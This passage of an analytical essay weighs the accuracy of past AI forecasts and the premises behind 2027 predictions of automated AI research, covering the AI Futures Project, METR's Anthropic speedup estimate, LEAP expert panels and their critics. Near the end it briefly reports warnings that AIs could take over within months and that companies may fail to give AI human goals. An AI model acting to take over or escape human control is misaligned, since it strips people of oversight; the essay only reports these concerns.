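However, the tournament's climate questions suggest that the experts did better on AI because they tended to expect faster progress than the superforecasters. They expected faster progress on climate technology too, and were less accurate there. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, the experts by more. Over all 38 questions scored so far, the two groups were about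 equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple formula that extended the current trend.

Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This helped more than choosing the right kind of forecaster, but not enough to clearly beat extrapolating the trend. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans by 2030 were about as accurate over one year as those who expected it later.

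Company leaders are the main group whose forecasts have been too optimistic. Todd suggests that reading a leader's "six months" as 6 to 18 months would have worked fairly well. An important forecast can soon be tested. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic telling the American government in March 2025 that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. AI has arguably met that standard in mathematics, but METR's tests of research judgment suggest that it hasn't across most disciplines.

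### How far forecasters move

Cotra and Greenblatt each changed an important forecast after a few months of surprising results. They moved in opposite directions, and later data suggest that both moved too far. The AI Futures Project has also moved its forecasts for the "automated coder" back and forth. The term means the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI.

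In April 2025, Lifland's median for a milestone slightly stronger than the automated coder was 2030. His median for the automated coder itself was early 2032 by early 2026 and moved to mid-2030 in April, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August it was January 2030, close to his 2025 forecast for the stronger milestone. Between early 2026 and August, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to November 2027. Both forecasters shortened their timelines again in November, after METR reported a speedup at Anthropic that even Kokotajlo had given less than a 4% chance in August.

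Large revisions can be reasonable, since good forecasters should respond to evidence. But a forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should make it now. People who have raised their estimates after nearly every new model should therefore consider raising them before the next one, while those whose estimates swing both ways should probably react less to each model. In 2026, forecasts have generally moved towards faster progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) found that both groups expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months before.

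### Limits of the record

The record provides far fewer independent tests than the number of questions suggests. Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have been scored, and several of the scored questions on AI measured the same improvement in language models. Most of the recent forecasts also cover 2025 and 2026, when progress was unusually fast. Forecasters who predicted fast progress for those years therefore look skilful, but a slowdown would have made those who predicted slow progress look skilful instead.

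People tend to remember forecasts that turned out very well, such as Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like", or very badly, such as Elon Musk's repeated promises of self-driving cars. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who missed the date on Kokotajlo's essay could take it for a slightly garbled history of the following four years. A forecaster's complete record is more informative. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded all 69 of its forecasts from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. But the 48% hit rate is hard to interpret without a probability for each forecast, because a forecaster who makes bold predictions should miss many of them.

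Benchmarks often become too easy to be useful before a forecast's target date. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that models reach top scores within months on tests designed to last for years. The METR staff who forecast time horizons for 2026 anticipated this, and gave only about a 60% chance that METR would be able to report a comparable number. A replacement test may be harder, as METR's was, so the same model's results can make a forecast look right on one test and wrong on the other.

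How accurate a forecast looks can depend on how it is graded. The AI Futures Project found in February that time horizons were growing at 66% of the pace shown on a graph it had published, but the graph contained an error, and they were growing at 104% of the pace its model had actually predicted. There is also a dispute over when AI will match superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster expected this by 2028 and the median expert by 2030. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, which employs many superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from 2024 and that the comparison becomes less reliable every month.

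Almost none of these forecasts were made five years ahead. Accuracy over one year may not carry over to five, and in the tournament, people's short-term accuracy was unrelated to their views on long-term risk. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, the experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

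## What current five-year forecasts assume

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project forecast that AI would take over AI research in 2027. Six months earlier, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had guessed that AGI would arrive around 2050, if it arrives this century at all. The dates differ partly because the forecasts are about different events, and AI could replace researchers at AI companies years before it could replace lawyers or managers. The project also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. But forecasters who define their terms the same way still disagree, usually because they differ on one or two premises.

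### Automated AI research in 2027

The project's November update, by Lifland and colleagues, covers two milestones. A company has a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) roughly when it would rather rely on AI alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, so it could do all white-collar work. All the forecasters think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

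These dates are much earlier than the group's August forecasts. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines, gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasts changed mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which the forecasters calculated that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's August distribution implied less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November.

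| Method | What it extends | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's recent improvement at choosing research ideas | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The growing research uplift from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | July or December 2027 |
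| Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop that is already strong enough to accelerate | Some time in 2027 |
| Full model | Simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of these methods don't depend on AI progress accelerating further. The research-taste method extends the recent pace, and its dates are only five to seven months later than those of the full model, which includes feedback. Some of that difference comes from the full model's higher starting point for research taste. The SAR forecast therefore depends more on whether the pace since late 2025 is real and will last than on whether gains compound, so rejecting compounding doesn't refute it.

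The dates agree fairly well, but the methods rely on much of the same evidence. If METR overestimated the speedup at Anthropic, or if Anthropic's staff exaggerate their gains, several of the dates are too early for the same reason. Mowshowitz quotes a similar calculation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly near full automation by the end of that year. Todd extended the same Anthropic data, so his calculation doesn't independently confirm the other dates.

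Research taste is the premise with the most contradictory evidence. In the full model's median case, AI's taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which the forecasters cite in their August update, put Claude Opus 5 level with expert humans on tasks with checkable answers. Yet the same model scored near chance when Baig and colleagues asked it to choose between safety research proposals. Both results could be right if models learn taste mainly where experiments give quick, clear answers. SAR would then depend on how much of AI research offers such experiments.

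### What the full model could not explain

The AI Futures Model simulates how computing power, human labour and automation combine to improve AI. Its earlier version used METR's time horizons to decide when AI would reach the "automated coder" milestone. Nobody knows what time horizon that milestone requires. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* explains that Kokotajlo lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one in April because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months.

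In August, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to set the milestone. Their favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially. If the uplift is u today and the part above 1 doubles every d months, then after t months:

coding uplift = 1 + (u − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the automated coder milestone. The part of the uplift above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone around May 2028. A doubling time of 3.6 months would move it to November 2027. If the doubling time is 5 months but today's uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible value, the milestone moves to spring 2030. In the full model, the doubling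 time can also shorten as AI takes over more of the coding.

The third way uses revenue. AI companies' revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, and the forecasters guess how much a company would earn once it had an automated coder. Kokotajlo found it striking that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

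The forecasters also adjust the model's output. In August the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. Brendan Halstead lowered this to 60%, mostly to allow for things the model leaves out. Lifland also moved the date later, partly because a shortage of training data could slow progress.

For the November update, the forecasters kept the model and its inputs but used only the simulated runs in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7 times by November 2026. The median date for SAR in those runs was February 2027. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May made the dates later, because the speedup grows more slowly in runs that meet both conditions than in a typical run that reaches 1.7.

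Discarding runs in this way treats METR's estimate as correct, although METR itself is very unsure how much of the acceleration came from AI. If METR were five times as likely to report such a speedup when it was real as when it wasn't, a prior chance of 4% would rise to only 17%. The forecasters could reasonably give the 4% little weight because it came from a model that gave the reported speedup a low probability, but that is also a reason to give less weight to the same model's dates for 2027.

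They looked for the model's mistake in its inputs and its structure but reached no strong conclusion. This matters for forecasts beyond SAR, because the simple extrapolations end there. If the model underestimated how much AI helps with coding, later stages may be unaffected, but if it misjudged how fast research effort improves AI, every later date changes.

In February 2026, a METR researcher published a model that forecasts when AI will have automated nearly all of AI research. METR describes it as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, so agreement between the two would be weaker evidence than agreement between independently built models. The METR model also predates the findings at Anthropic and covers only AI research.

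### Objections to the November update

Karthik Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's conclusions about Anthropic, then became less comfortable with them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects most to the step from SAR to TED-AI. The AI Futures Model treats TED-AI as one more milestone of AI research. People with long timelines often expect this step to be slow because AI would have to collect data in other fields. METR's report contains no evidence about that, so someone could accept every number in the report and still expect AI to take many years to master medicine or management.

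Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the speedup at Anthropic. METR didn't rule out computing power for experiments as a cause. If it grew at twice its usual rate, a model by Ryan Greenblatt implies 1.24 times the usual progress without any help from AI. Dividing METR's 1.9 by 1.24 leaves about 1.5 for AI and everything else. Tadepalli thinks faster growth in computing power is very likely, since a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments. In that case, though, AI indirectly caused some of the extra experiments.

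Tadepalli earlier assumed an uplift of 7 at Anthropic, well below the 12 that its staff reported. Tadepalli now finds even 7 implausible because it implies that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. This follows from Greenblatt's model, in which the value of extra researchers grows roughly with the square root of their number, so making everyone 7 times as fast is worth as much as having 49 times the staff.

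OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 40% of headcount or 30% of the team's computing power. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to working about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall AI progress by only 10% to 12%, but expects the true effect to be somewhat larger. The comparison with GPT-5.2 is useful because the model dates from late 2025, around when METR's acceleration starts. But the answers come from another company, and people may find it as hard to imagine losing 40% of their colleagues as to estimate their own productivity.

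Google's recent progress is a further reason for doubt. Tadepalli had expected Google DeepMind to be out of contention because OpenAI and Anthropic had stronger internal models, but Google's newest Gemini models have largely closed the gap among publicly released models. If AI assistance were already decisive, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. This is fairly weak evidence, because Google may still trail in unreleased models, as Tadepalli grants, and could have caught up by spending more on computing power.

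Mowshowitz (2026) takes a position between the two in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the probability of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%. Mowshowitz would be surprised but not shocked if, without a slowdown, nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz and Tadepalli disagree most about carry-over from AI research to other work, because Mowshowitz expects SAR to lead quickly to AI that can do everything else and Tadepalli does not.

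### What the expert panels forecast

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) when most panellists would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, according to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, an AI had to be on sale and outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks. Running the AI could cost at most five times as much as human labour.

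The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it would, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these conditional chances by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

This definition is easier to meet than TED-AI in one way, because it requires the level of a 90th-percentile professional rather than a top expert. It is harder in others, because it sets a price limit and requires a majority of panellists to recognise the achievement. These differences could separate the dates by a few years, but hardly by more than twenty.

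The experts' answers about time horizons are hard to reconcile. In April, METR's longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. But the median forecast for reaching 8 hours was 2030. That means the horizon would more than double within eight months, then take more than three years to grow another 2.4-fold. Superforecasters expected 8 hours by 2028. During the survey, METR added a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours. If the horizon kept doubling every 7 months, as it did from 2019 to 2025, it would reach 8 hours in early 2027.

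Panellists may have expected an unusual slowdown, or they may have thought less carefully about the later date. They answered six months before METR's findings at Anthropic, which is one reason to expect their next dates to be earlier. Past underestimates like those Todd found are another reason.

In 2025 the institute reported, from an earlier LEAP question, that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, with AI doing years of research in days or weeks. But the panellists had estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress at the end of 2030. That estimate can differ from the probability of rapid progress. For example, a panellist might see a 10% chance that 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" and a 90% chance that 15% would. The expected share is then about 23%, although the panellist sees only a 10% chance of rapid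 progress.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, argues that respondents probably misread the long question, and recommends asking directly for the probability. The LEAP team corrected its wording but maintained that the problem doesn't affect its main findings. If many respondents did misread the question, the 23% may be close to what they believed, but nobody can tell from the answers.

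In a smaller study that came closer to the dispute over feedback, the institute and METR (2025) asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters to suppose that AI matches top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and to estimate the chance that AI progress would then become more than three times as fast. Unlike forecasts of when AGI will arrive, this question separates what AI can do from how much that speeds up research. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has about doubled, but this doesn't settle the question, because the threshold is a tripling and Anthropic's AI doesn't yet match top researchers. With only 8 experts, one or two people can shift the median a lot.

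Forecasters disagree even when they define milestones carefully. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, finds that rewording a question about the same milestone can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. But it also finds that people with similar training, at the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

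### Forecasters who expect slower change

People with short and long AGI timelines predicted 2025 about equally well, so accuracy over one year is little evidence of which five-year view is right. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031 at the time, with Mechanize co-founder Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. They could agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what high scores lead to.

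Ramez Naam thinks benchmark scores are already misleading. He finds that, at 80% success, tasks in the *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long as those in OpenAI's and Google's internal data. If the gap keeps growing, as Naam found it did from June to October, forecasters can't assume that performance on real work trails benchmark performance by a fixed delay.

Greenblatt sees a much smaller gap between METR's tasks and everyday work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are only 2 or 3 times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that this gap isn't growing quickly. Horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check are about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, though Greenblatt had expected them to be 4 times longer.

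On those figures, an agent's horizon on easily checked software tasks is 40 to 60 times its horizon on ordinary company tasks. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that gap equals 19 to 21 months of progress. If the gap stayed that size, it would delay a forecast for ordinary work by less than two years, whereas Naam's growing gap could delay it indefinitely. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because Naam uses an 80% success rate and Greenblatt uses 50%. Repeating OpenAI's internal measurements with the same kinds of task through 2027 would show whether the gap is widening.

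Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow economic change could come true even if the AI Futures Project is right about superhuman AI researchers (SAR), unless AI speeds up its own adoption.

### The forecasts compared by premise

The table includes only what each side has said or clearly relies on.

| Premise | Lifland and colleagues | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Naam | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
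| Milestone | SAR, then TED-AI | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | Length of real tasks that AI completes | AI's effects on the economy |
| Measure used | Speedup from AI, research taste, reported uplift | Each panellist's own judgment | Internal data from OpenAI and Google | Past adoption and productivity |
| Trend window | Mostly since late 2025 | Each panellist's choice | June to October 2026 for growth | Decades |
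| Growth of computing power | Projected in the full model | Each panellist's choice | Not part of the comparison | Not central |
| Feedback | In the full model, but not most simple ones | Each panellist's choice | Sceptical | Obstacles outside AI remain |
| Carry-over from coding | TED-AI soon follows SAR | Needed in every non-physical occupation | Weak, with a growing gap | Slow, and different in each field |
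| Deliberate slowdown | Assumed not to happen | Possible | Not part of the comparison | Not needed for slow change |

The simple extrapolations include past growth in computing power without stating how long that growth will last, so the assumption is easy to miss. Halstead noted in August that the full model's figures for computing power dated from December 2025 and were probably too low, since AI companies had since planned more spending. That error would make the forecast too late for the next year or two, but it doesn't show whether the companies can still afford the same growth in 2030.

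### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters had not agreed on whether they were predicting what would happen or how soon it could happen. Their background materials implied that the forecasts allowed for government intervention, but some forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. The group now forecasts what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible.

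To turn such a forecast into a prediction, a reader has to account for the chance of a slowdown. For example, if a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by 2031 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and a slowdown is 30% likely, the overall chance is 48% (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%).

Several of the people who expect the fastest progress are campaigning for a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies aren't on track to make a superhuman researcher share human goals, and that China could probably steal the method for training one. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned in November that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until safety and security are much better. Mowshowitz notes that companies or governments could together limit the pace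 of progress, which would lengthen timelines.

Government restrictions on AI would differ in how directly they affect research. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists forecast when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. A ban on release would cut a company's revenue, but its researchers could still use the model to build the next one. A limit on the computing power that companies use for AI development would affect research directly. Since August, the AI Futures Model has simulated the leading model's training run, partly so that the forecasters can estimate the effect of such limits.

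If a slowdown does happen, it will be hard to judge the original forecasts. If SAR arrived late after a two-year pause, the forecast for full-speed development could have been either correct or badly mistaken. Forecasts of intermediate steps, such as research taste or the uplift in 2027, would provide evidence sooner.

### Changing only the probability of feedback

Davidson separates two conclusions that people often draw together from METR's findings. The first is that AI will fully automate AI research sooner, and the second is that progress will then keep accelerating even without more computing power. His view changed a lot on the first and moderately on the second.

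An illustrative forecast shows how much the second conclusion matters. Suppose TED-AI has a 55% chance of existing by the end of 2028 and a 90% chance by the end of 2031 if feedback sustains itself, but chances of 7% and 24% if feedback fades. The top and bottom rows of the table show these two cases, and the rows between them are weighted averages of the two.

| Chance that feedback sustains itself | TED-AI by end of 2028 | By end of 2029 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2031 |
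|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7% | 13% | 19% | 24% |
| 20% | 17% | 25% | 32% | 37% |
| 50% | 31% | 44% | 52% | 57% |
| 80% | 45% | 63% | 72% | 77% |
| 100% | 55% | 75% | 85% | 90% |

Raising the chance of self-sustaining feedback from 20% to 80% raises the forecast probability of TED-AI within five years from 37% to 77%, or about 6.6 percentage points for every 10. The median date moves from after 2031 to 2029. Two people could therefore agree on every measurement of coding ability and on when AI will automate research, yet publish very different dates for TED-AI.

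The forecast changes less for someone who thinks ordinary progress would nearly be enough. If the chance of TED-AI by the end of 2031 were 60% even with fading feedback, the same change would move the forecast only from 66% to 84%. That person's forecast depends more on how long computing power keeps growing and whether skill at AI research carries over to other work.
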